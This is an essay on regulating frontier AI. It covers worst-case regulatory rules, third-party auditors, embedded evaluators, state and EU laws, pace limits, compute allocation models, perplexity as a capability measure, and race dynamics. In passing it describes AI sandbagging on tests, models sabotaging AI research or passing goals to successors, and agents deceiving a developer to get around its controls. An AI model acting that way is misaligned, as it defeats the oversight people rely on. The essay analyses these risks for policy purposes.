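Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume that the developer learns about the danger in private. The regulator doesn't know what, if anything, the developer will discover, or how quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives the best result in the worst case.

The best rule combines a fixed tax with a hard quota. The developer pays the tax to begin risky research, and the amount doesn't depend on how far the research goes. The developer can stop at any time but cannot exceed the quota.

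A tax on each further step can fail badly, though it may look more natural. Suppose each stage of research has an expected gain of 10, and the developer would bear only a tenth of any harm. With a tax of 5 per stage, the developer continues as long as its own expected loss is below 5, so society's expected loss can be almost 50.

In the worst case, the stakes rise at every stage, but each stage without an accident reassures the developer just enough to continue. Society then loses almost 40 per stage on average, for as long as the research lasts. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism", because the developer accepts evidence that the regulator would not. This is most likely when harm would be sudden and extreme, since nothing goes wrong until the disaster.

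A tax of 9 per stage would prevent this, but it would also stop an early experiment with an expected gain of 8 and almost no danger. The fixed tax does not discourage such experiments, because once the developer has paid it, another stage costs nothing extra.

The quota limits the damage from weak optimism. If the developer learns nothing, it stops at a level of research that the regulator accepted on its initial evidence. If the developer finds bad news and stops sooner, the regulator would have wanted it to stop too, because in this model the developer is always more eager than the regulator.

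The quota doesn't have to be permanent. The regulator can raise or lower it as its own evidence changes, but should not raise it merely because the developer has become more confident. The regulator therefore needs enough expertise to learn independently. Without that expertise, it will either block progress for too long or end up relying on the developer.

The result covers only a single developer, assumes that nobody can undo research, and leaves out liability for past harm. A rule built for the worst case will also stop some useful work in ordinary cases. The regulator also needs something to count. For AI, training compute is probably the easiest, but a quota on it would go out of date just as SB 53's threshold does.

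### Who judges the evidence

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Results that cluster just inside a limit are a good sign that somebody is gaming the test.

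The researchers then assigned auditors at random to some of the plants, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These changes cut by 80 percent the share of plants falsely reported as meeting the standard, and the plants polluted less.

Ball proposes that governments authorise private bodies to certify frontier AI companies. Joining would be voluntary, and companies that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers would compete, which might produce better methods than a single agency would. But a company could look for the most lenient certifier, much as plants in Gujarat could choose their auditors. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this. The legal protection would still remove some of the pressure that liability puts on developers.

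The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But government agencies can also depend too heavily on companies. Boeing employees did much of the US aviation regulator's work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two crashes of the plane in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

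### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access like an employee's. The evaluator can notice things the company would leave out of a report, such as a test that staff quietly dropped.

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. The evaluators would check Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and track figures such as how the company divides its compute. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that this work has begun and that a White House accord has called for similar steps across the industry.

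The main precedent is banking, where US regulators have long kept teams of examiners at the largest banks. Their presence has not always prevented large losses. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although one regulator alone had about 65 examiners at the bank.

Examiners who spend years with the same people may also become too sympathetic to them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, in 2012. She said it fired her for refusing to soften a critical finding, which the New York Fed denied.

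The verdict also depends on the regulator. Many American banks alternate between state and federal examiners on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal et al., 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did. Since the banks were the same, the difference probably came from the examiners. It should therefore also help to rotate the staff who examine AI companies and to use more than one examining organisation.

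Bank examiners have an important advantage over AI evaluators, because the law gives them access and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them. AI companies invite their evaluators and negotiate the terms, as Anthropic did when it kept the right to redact METR's assessment. Giving evaluators a legal right of access would help, as would paying them from a common fund and requiring that a regulator always receive the unredacted report.

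### Failing the test and losing permission

A regulator can withdraw part of a permission, as California did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways. On 5 November, three of the taxis entered a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, though nobody was hurt there. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

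The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar driverless cars from freeways. It had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo had paused its freeway rides, reported more than a dozen incursions to federal regulators, and later resumed service. Before lifting the order this time, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

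Waymo's city rides continue, and the company can still test on freeways with a specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in other states, where California's order did not apply.

Waymo reports that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. A good average can hide a specific fault, so it made sense to restrict freeway driving and leave the rest of the service alone. A narrow penalty is also easier to impose, because the regulator doesn't have to choose between ignoring the fault and closing the business.

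A company that conceals evidence needs a harsher response. In October 2023, a car run by Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had not told the DMV about the dragging, and Cruise never resumed its driverless taxi service.

Withdrawing a medicine can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on limited evidence and required a further trial. That trial failed in 2019, but the maker contested the withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until 2023. A permission that expires unless the company produces new evidence would avoid this problem, because delay would no longer favour the company.

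### The law on frontier AI

No American state requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a frontier model. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. It also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks if they report serious dangers. Brookings describes this approach as a way to build evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology.

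New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it has similar requirements but gives companies less time to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

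| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main duties** | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models | Publish a safety framework | Test models, reduce systemic risks and keep models secure |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| **Largest fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | 3 percent of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
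| **Power to order a model's withdrawal** | No | No | Yes |

The American fines are tiny for the companies they cover. At its rate of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI would take in $1 million in about 13 minutes, and the largest European fine it could face would be about $1.2 billion.

Under SB 53, each company writes the framework it must follow, so a cautious company could, by promising more, expose itself to more penalties than a careless one. The California Legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. The law therefore mainly keeps companies from abandoning or ignoring what they have already promised.

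Incident reporting has gaps too. SB 53 covers bodily injury from a loss of control or a stolen model, and harm from a catastrophic event, meaning one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property. The Hugging Face break-in, which hurt nobody, would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Regulators would probably not hear about many of the near misses they could learn most from.

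It is unclear what the European rules on reporting AI incidents cover. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service. The company has not said whether it told European regulators about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI thinks uncertainty about the law's coverage may be part of the reason.

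Federal practice in the United States has become stricter without a new law. A June 2026 executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement and called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

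The government can evidently stop a release quickly, but companies and the public cannot see what standard it applies. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Without knowing the standard, developers cannot prepare evidence that they meet it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it equally to rival companies.

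The Institute for Security and Technology finds a different weakness in a proposed framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would evaluate every frontier model before release. The office could not block a model, and a developer could release one if the office missed its evaluation deadline. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on the office's staffing. The 60-day rule for medicines had the same flaw before 1962, and Kelsey's persistence overcame it in only one case.

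### Proposals for a stricter law

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the executive order should go further and make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator for each frontier developer. It also recommended that federal law override state law only on the safety matters that the federal law covered.

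*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the five principles for legislation in Amodei's November essay. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine each model for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Embedded evaluators would have access at every frontier company. The other two principles would limit how fast AI improves itself and how fast the industry progresses overall.

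The government could block internal training and use as well as sales, which would close the gap that thalidomide exposed in the old drug law. Amodei also wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, which would be a clear improvement on the events of June.

A leading company's role in designing its own rules is reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei himself writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

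Rules can protect established companies even if nobody intends this. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $40 billion and 20 percent for one that brings in $100 million. Exempting small companies, as SB 53 does with its $500 million revenue threshold, reduces this problem. Regulatory capture is more likely if a rule requires little beyond what the largest companies already do, if those companies help write the tests, or if new companies stop entering the market while safety results stay the same.

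### Bans, and work that moves elsewhere

Strict conditions can also push work to places with weaker rules. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 self-driving Uber cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian there, the first such death involving a self-driving car.

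A ban creates the same temptation, but stronger. A ban is most likely to hold if the technology has one of the features Sandberg identified: visible facilities, little demand or a single point of enforcement. With nuclear weapons, for example, governments failed to keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict materials and key components because enrichment plants are expensive and hard to hide. Even so, political pressure did more than legal restrictions to stop the weapons spreading.

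US policy on online gambling relied on a single point of enforcement. A 2006 law barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, but did not ban gambling itself. Some people got around the law, but it prevented a large industry from developing to serve American customers.

Bans on recreational drugs have none of these advantages, since demand is high and small laboratories are easy to hide. Production and use remain widespread, and the main effect of the bans has been to reduce scientific research. Bans on AI development could also make its dangers harder to discover, because the law-abiding researchers who might have found them are often the first to stop.

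A ban on government funding for research may only change who pays for it. In 1996 Congress stopped federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Private funders continued to support the work, and some states later funded it to keep researchers from moving abroad.

Frontier AI meets the condition about facilities fairly well. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, and nearly all the most advanced chips come from a few factories, which gives governments a possible place to enforce limits. But demand is very high, and several countries want to lead. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling as fast as Ball estimates, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need only 800 in three years. A ban enforced through chips could therefore work for a few years at most, unless governments kept lowering the limit.

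## Limiting the pace of development

A condition on release applies to one product at a time, so a company that meets it can sell the product and immediately start on a stronger one. If a much more capable AI model arrives every few months, safety researchers may never fully understand any of them, even if each one passes its tests. A pace limit restricts how fast capability grows from one model to the next, including in models that the company uses only internally, so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

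In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published about a week later, sets out four options that the United States could adopt alone: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a limit on the models used for AI research, and a risk ceiling (an upper limit on the hazard rate a developer may create).

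### What a government can limit

| What the rule limits | Example | What an inspector has to observe | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No model may score above an agreed level | Test results for every model, including unreleased ones | Companies can train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Total compute | A maximum for each company or training run | Chips, data centres and large training runs | Better algorithms get more out of the same chips |
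| Share of compute used for research | At least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research | What the company's chips are working on | Safety research and capability research look alike |
| Models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models staff use, and for what | Somebody has to decide what counts as AI research |
| Hazard | At most a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | Everything that bears on the risk, including security and unreleased models | The estimate depends on judgment |

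A limit on total compute is the easiest to check, but the government would have to keep lowering it as algorithms become more efficient.

A pause is also fairly easy to verify. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, so an inspector would mainly look for prohibited training. But a company could spend the pause preparing data for later training, and its engineers could still find more efficient ways to run existing models. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until a government can enforce something better.

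If companies had to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, they would have at most 5 percent left for building stronger models. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, the AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results of that research. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models' capabilities would then pay the whole cost and give the findings to its rivals. But if companies had to publish everything, they would be discouraged from testing safety methods on their most advanced systems, because that could reveal trade secrets. The proposal therefore allows some exceptions and starts the safety share at about 5 percent.

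Inspectors would also have to check that outside customers are independent of the company. A company could sell access to a firm that uses the model to generate training data and sells the data back. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

Limiting the models used for AI research has the most effect if AI is greatly speeding up that research, and little effect if it isn't. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve itself could therefore accept such a limit. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

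A risk ceiling is the only one of these rules that directly rewards safety. A company could keep advancing if it switched to a safer design, even one that needed ten times as much computing. Several independent assessors would estimate the risk for the coming period, and the government would average their estimates. But companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A breach would also be much harder to prove than a breach of a compute rule.

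Even a ceiling of 1 percent a month would allow an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. The AI Futures Project chose 1 percent because it thinks the United States might achieve this while staying ahead of China, not because it considers the risk acceptable.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

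*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) works out how a regulator should limit a technology when the company knows more about its dangers than the regulator does. Their 2024 paper recommended a quota on risky research. The new model also covers dangers that take time to discover, such as a side effect that appears only after a year of use. In this model, the company decides at each date how far to scale up the technology, and nobody can scale it back down.

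The best rule in this model is a cap on the technology's scale that changes over time. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. That choice depends on what the regulator has learned from the technology's use so far and from the passage of time, not on what the company says it has learned. Below the cap, the company pays no tax and can go as slowly as it likes.

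Suppose a company can run a new AI system at half scale or full scale for two years, and the regulator estimates a 10 percent chance that the system is dangerous. Each year at half scale brings society 10 units of benefit if the system is safe and 60 units of harm if it is dangerous. At full scale, both figures double. The regulator will know whether the system is dangerous after a year of use at either scale, but will learn nothing by waiting without using it.

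Starting at full scale is worth 2 × (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 120) = 12 to society over two years. Starting at half scale is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 in the first year. In the second year the company expands to full scale if the system is safe and stays at half scale if it is dangerous, so that year is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 60 = 12. The total is 15, so the regulator sets the first year's cap at half scale.

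Suppose the company bears only half the harm. Starting at full scale is worth 24 to it and starting gradually is worth 21, so without the cap it would start at full scale. But if it privately discovers that the chance of danger is 50 percent, it would lose 15 on average even at half scale, so it chooses not to start. Society avoids an expected loss of 45, even though the regulator never learns of the discovery.

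The cap gives the best worst-case guarantee for much the same reason as the quota in the earlier paper. If the company knows no more than the regulator, it can at most scale up to the cap, and society gets the regulator's best plan. If the company has worse news, it slows down only when society would want it to.

A rule is also more credible if the regulator will still want to apply it later. A regulator that offered a company lower charges for scaling up towards the cap would later want to withdraw the offer, because the lower charges could tempt the company to continue after bad news. The regulator would have no reason to change the speed limit, because the cap at each date is the one it would choose if it were starting again from there. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other rule gives the same worst-case guarantee and is one the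 regulator would still want to keep later.

The proof covers one company and a technology whose scale a single number can describe. It also assumes that the regulator's own evidence is good enough to plan with. The result still holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

### Keeping both a risk ceiling and a deadline

A government that restricts its own companies will usually also want to limit the delay, in case a foreign rival catches up. Gan asks whether a government can promise both a risk ceiling and a deadline when nobody knows how productive safety research will be.

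The main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. They include its estimate of a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, here a loss of control over AI, during 18 months of full-speed development. That period ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A rival would need about a year to catch up, so no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months.

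Gan estimates the productivity of safety research from the group's guess that a system of risk ceilings could cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent. Gan adds the assumption that the system works like a 12-month pause at the start. If such a pause achieved the same reduction, each month of safety research at the usual 5 percent of compute would remove about 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

The ceiling in the example is a hazard of 0.049 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without safety research, simply running the final model would create a hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94 percent chance of catastrophe within one month. The hazard must therefore fall by a factor of

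2.82 ÷ 0.049 ≈ 57

which takes about 5.8 halvings. If a company put all its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them would take 17.2 months. Companies have 30 months in total, the original 18 plus the 12 months of permitted delay. Safety research must therefore be at least

17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57

times as productive as assumed. If it is any less productive, no rule can keep both promises. Even 0.57 is a generous minimum, because it leaves no compute for developing the models.

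Adding compute speeds up safety research less than proportionally. In the model, when a company devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety research, half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, such as what it learns from watching AI models in use. The other half grows with the square root of the compute. Raising the share from 5 to 100 percent multiplies the compute by 20 but the rate of learning by only 0.5 + 0.5 × √20, or about 2.7.

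Gan then describes a policy, called learn-then-replay, that comes close to the minimum:

1. For 12 months, companies put all their compute into safety research and build no stronger models.
2. Their compute grows fourfold during that year. Capability research originally needed half their compute, so the same amount is now only an eighth of the total.
3. They follow the original 18-month course of development a year late, using an eighth of their compute for capability research and the rest for safety.

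Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers would receive no AI services for the first 30 months, but over five years they would lose 13 percent of the services' value. The loss is that small only because services grow so fast that most of their value comes near the end of the five years.

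That would be very hard to carry out. A company would have no revenue from customers for 30 months, yet Gan assumes that its compute keeps doubling every six months. Governments or investors would have to pay for the chips.

A regulator that knew safety research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a version in which customers lose much less. Companies could spend 7.5 months on safety alone, then use 21 percent of their compute for capability research, 40 percent for safety and 39 percent for customers. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent. They would still lose about half the value of the first two years.

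The ceiling on the hazard still allows a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at 0.049 for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − e^(−0.049 × 30), or about 77 percent. The learn-then-replay policy has a much lower chance of catastrophe because its hazard stays well below the ceiling until near the end. A government that cares about the total danger could also limit the cumulative hazard.

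### Taking compute from customers or from research

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, also by Gan, uses the same scenario to examine where extra compute for safety should come from. The regulator minimizes total risk, with no monthly ceiling, while limiting how much service customers lose. In the main example, customers can lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

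The simplest rule keeps each share of compute constant throughout the period. Capability research stays at 50 percent, the share for customers falls from 45 to 35 percent, and the share for safety research rises from 5 to 15 percent. This lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent. If companies do more of the safety research early, the chance falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers. More than a third of compute goes to safety at first, and that share falls in steps until it is back at 5 percent at about month 15 of the 18, when AI has made half of the period's gains in capability. Early research protects against more of the later danger, and customers give up less because the models are weaker and there is less compute to lose.

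In this example, slowing capability research as well would reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than one percentage point. Slowing research helps more if customers can give up more, or if research already takes more than about 64 percent of compute, as it may at Anthropic. With a limit of 69 percent on customers' losses, the best rule found for slowing research as well leaves a 21 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent if all the extra compute comes from customers.

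| | Learn, then replay | Early safety research paid for by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in development | 12 months | None |
| Loss of services over five years | 13% | 0.4% |
| Chance of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as assumed | 2% | 51% |
| Meets the monthly risk ceiling | Yes | Not required |

The results differ mainly because learn-then-replay takes over 30 times as much from customers. The policy that takes less from customers may be worth adopting as a first step, but it is far from safe, with a 51 percent chance of catastrophe. The two papers agree that safety research should come early, but this is only weak confirmation because they share an author, a scenario and most of their assumptions.

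### The dispute over how to measure capability

A limit on capability needs a measure that all companies can use. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed one on 22 November. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is

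average of −ln(probability assigned to the token that actually came next)

A lower score is better. If a model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, it would score −ln(0.5), or about 0.69.

OpenAI released some of its own scores, and *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists them. The middle column of the table shows them converted into a typical probability, using natural logarithms.

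| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | Model or capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities, which OpenAI expects |

Perplexity has an advantage over counting compute, because it falls when algorithms improve as well as when companies use more chips. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but considers it "directionally much better than just compute". A company can also measure perplexity before it turns a newly trained model into a product.

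On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people. They said companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on the limits together.

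Under the proposal, a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the next threshold. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the proposal, therefore goes too far when it describes the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. But the two principles do not specify where the thresholds are, what safeguards would be sufficient or who would decide. Until somebody settles these points, a company could always argue that the limit should move.

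As Kaplan noted, perplexity also does not capture how reinforcement learning makes models more capable, so a limit based on perplexity could push companies towards that kind of training.

According to overfeed.news, OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its post, noting that letting a model reason step by step before it answers does not lower its perplexity. A company could therefore keep a model's perplexity at the permitted score while making the model more capable in other ways.

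Perplexity scores could also be easy to manipulate. A company could reduce every probability its model gives by a tenth and spread the difference over unlikely tokens. This would add −ln(0.9), or about 0.1, to the score, so a model that scores 0.70 would appear to score about 0.80. The company could undo the change before using the model. This would hide a larger gap than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so inspectors would have to run the test on the original model themselves.

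Companies would also need to test their models on a common set of texts. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores are measured on its internal source code. Another company's model might do worse because the code is unfamiliar. A fair test would use new text that no company had trained on, and the organisers would have to keep replacing it.

The main alternative is to combine many tests of what models can do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places models and tests on a single scale of capability and difficulty. Two models that took different tests can then be compared, as long as other models' results link those tests. The AI Futures Project suggests one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, as a possible basis for pacing, ideally with some private tests to make it harder to manipulate.

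Combined scores have problems too, because a model can solve harder tasks if evaluators give it more computing. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that raising the usual computing limits changes both a model's measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. A rule would have to specify how much computing evaluators must allow, and raise the amount as computing gets cheaper.

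Perplexity can still be useful, but its weaknesses are good reasons not to rely on it alone. Inspectors could measure it soon after a model's initial training, then test the finished model on difficult tasks, giving it plenty of computing power. A strong result on either measure could trigger a closer examination. This would make it much harder for a company to stay under the limit by shifting its efforts from prediction to reinforcement learning.

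### When slowing down could increase the danger

A pause stops new advances but leaves existing models running. In Gan's scenario, the benefit of pausing for another month is

hazard still to come × share of it that the month's research removes − hazard of the current model

At the start, this is about 1.386 × 0.086 − 0.002 = 0.117, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. By month 16, the current model is much more dangerous and less hazard is still to come, so a pause with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good.

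The AI Futures Project would rather gain most of the extra time late in the process, because more capable AI could help with safety research. Gan's results give this argument limited support. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end, an immediate pause is still best. If that happens and half of what researchers learn early stops being useful, the best time to start the pause is month 9. Even then, waiting reduces the chance of catastrophe only from 30 to 27 percent, and the hazard could exceed the monthly ceiling before or after the pause.

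An early pause therefore looks safer in this model, but it may be harder to obtain politically because the danger is less visible. The AI Futures Project warns that waiting also carries political risk, because a government might change its mind, or more dangerous capabilities might arrive before everyone agrees to act.

Another worry is that delayed gains will arrive in a rush once a pause ends, though this rush can reduce the danger. Companies could keep buying chips during the pause and then use them all at once. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause quadruples a company's compute and doubles the speed of research at a given level of capability. If the pause comes at the very start and safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe still falls by almost 5 percentage points, because companies spend less time at the later, more dangerous levels.

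That result depends on the assumption that each advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes each advance more dangerous, the benefit could disappear. A government can prevent much of the rush by limiting research after the pause as well as during it. The learn-then-replay policy does this by cutting capability research from half of compute to an eighth, which keeps development at its original pace.

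Weak safety research is a more serious problem. If it is half as productive as assumed, Gan's risk ceiling delays development by 25 months instead of 12. If it is a quarter as productive, the delay is 52 months, long enough for a rival to overtake. A rule that fixes shares of compute keeps development on schedule, but leaves more danger if safety research is weak.

If safety research achieves nothing, some pace limits raise the chance of catastrophe. In the scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7 percent of compute raises it by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer with dangerous models. Requiring companies to use older models for AI research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

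Compute can be moved from customers to safety research without delaying development. If the research fails, customers have lost some services, but nobody has spent longer exposed to danger. The benefit could still shrink if the research made models more capable as well as safer. The AI Futures Project recommends trying a minimum share of compute for safety research, set between 5 and 20 percent, before adopting stricter limits. A trial could show whether safety methods developed on one model still work on the next, which would be especially useful for a regulator to know before promising both a ceiling and a deadline.

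## Getting competitors and countries to hold back together

A government can slow down the companies in its own country, but foreign rivals may then catch up. A company that slows down alone takes the same risk. Either might be willing to slow down if it could count on its rivals to do the same.

### Why races make developers careless

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and some maximum. It then chooses a level of caution between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which makes its AI completely safe. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins. If the winner's AI causes a disaster, every team loses everything.

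Suppose the maximum skill is 2, and a team gains nothing if a rival wins, even safely. The model's formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team benefits from its own caution only if it wins the race. It wins less often with five teams than with two, but being slightly less cautious still raises its chance of winning by just as much. Teams therefore become less cautious as more join the race.

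Information adds to the danger because teams can see when the race is close. If everyone's skill is public, the best team can be only as cautious as its lead allows. It can be completely safe if it leads by 1 or more, but if two teams are almost level, the winner takes hardly any care. The average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. Teams without this information can't choose to cut their caution just when a small cut would decide the race.

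The danger also depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other. If each of five uninformed teams valued a rival's safe victory half as much as its own, the chance of disaster would fall from 60 to 20 percent. An agreement to share the winner's profits could therefore make a race safer even if nobody agreed to slow down.

### When pacing is more profitable than racing

The teams in that model choose once and cannot react to each other. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. A safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced company is above the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

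A company's profit grows at the rate α when it races and shrinks at the rate β when its rival races. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep level with the threshold, which is what pacing means here, their profits grow only g times as fast, but they face no danger. With a constant hazard and a discount rate r, the values of the two paths, as multiples of the first year's profit, are

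pacing together: 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))

racing together: 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + hazard)

Pacing is therefore worth at least as much to both companies when

hazard ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right-hand side is the growth the companies give up. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, the hazard has to be at least 0.05 a year, or about a 5 percent chance of disaster within a year. If the hazard rises as they get further above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same.

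The companies may not reach the outcome that this comparison shows they would prefer. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth at the rate (1 − g)α, and its rival's progress still reduces its profit. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.20, that rate is 0.15, so the companies may both race when the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, even though both would prefer to pace. The table assumes a discount rate of 15 percent and counts an outcome as stable if neither company would gain by abandoning it alone.

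| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.3 | 10 | Racing |
| 0.05 | 10 | 10 | Either |
| 0.10 | 6.7 | 10 | Either |
| 0.20 | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with only about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. Even this small loss is enough to keep the race going. In this middle range, an agreement works by assuring each company that the other will slow down too.

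Faster safety research makes agreement easier. If g were 0.8, the companies would prefer pacing above a hazard of 0.02, and racing together would stop being stable above 0.06. Faster profit growth makes agreement harder. If racing together raised profits by 50 percent a year rather than 10, with g back at 0.5, the companies would prefer pacing only above a hazard of 0.25, a 22 percent chance of disaster within a year. The public would want them to slow down at a much lower hazard, because the companies in the model count only their own lost profits.

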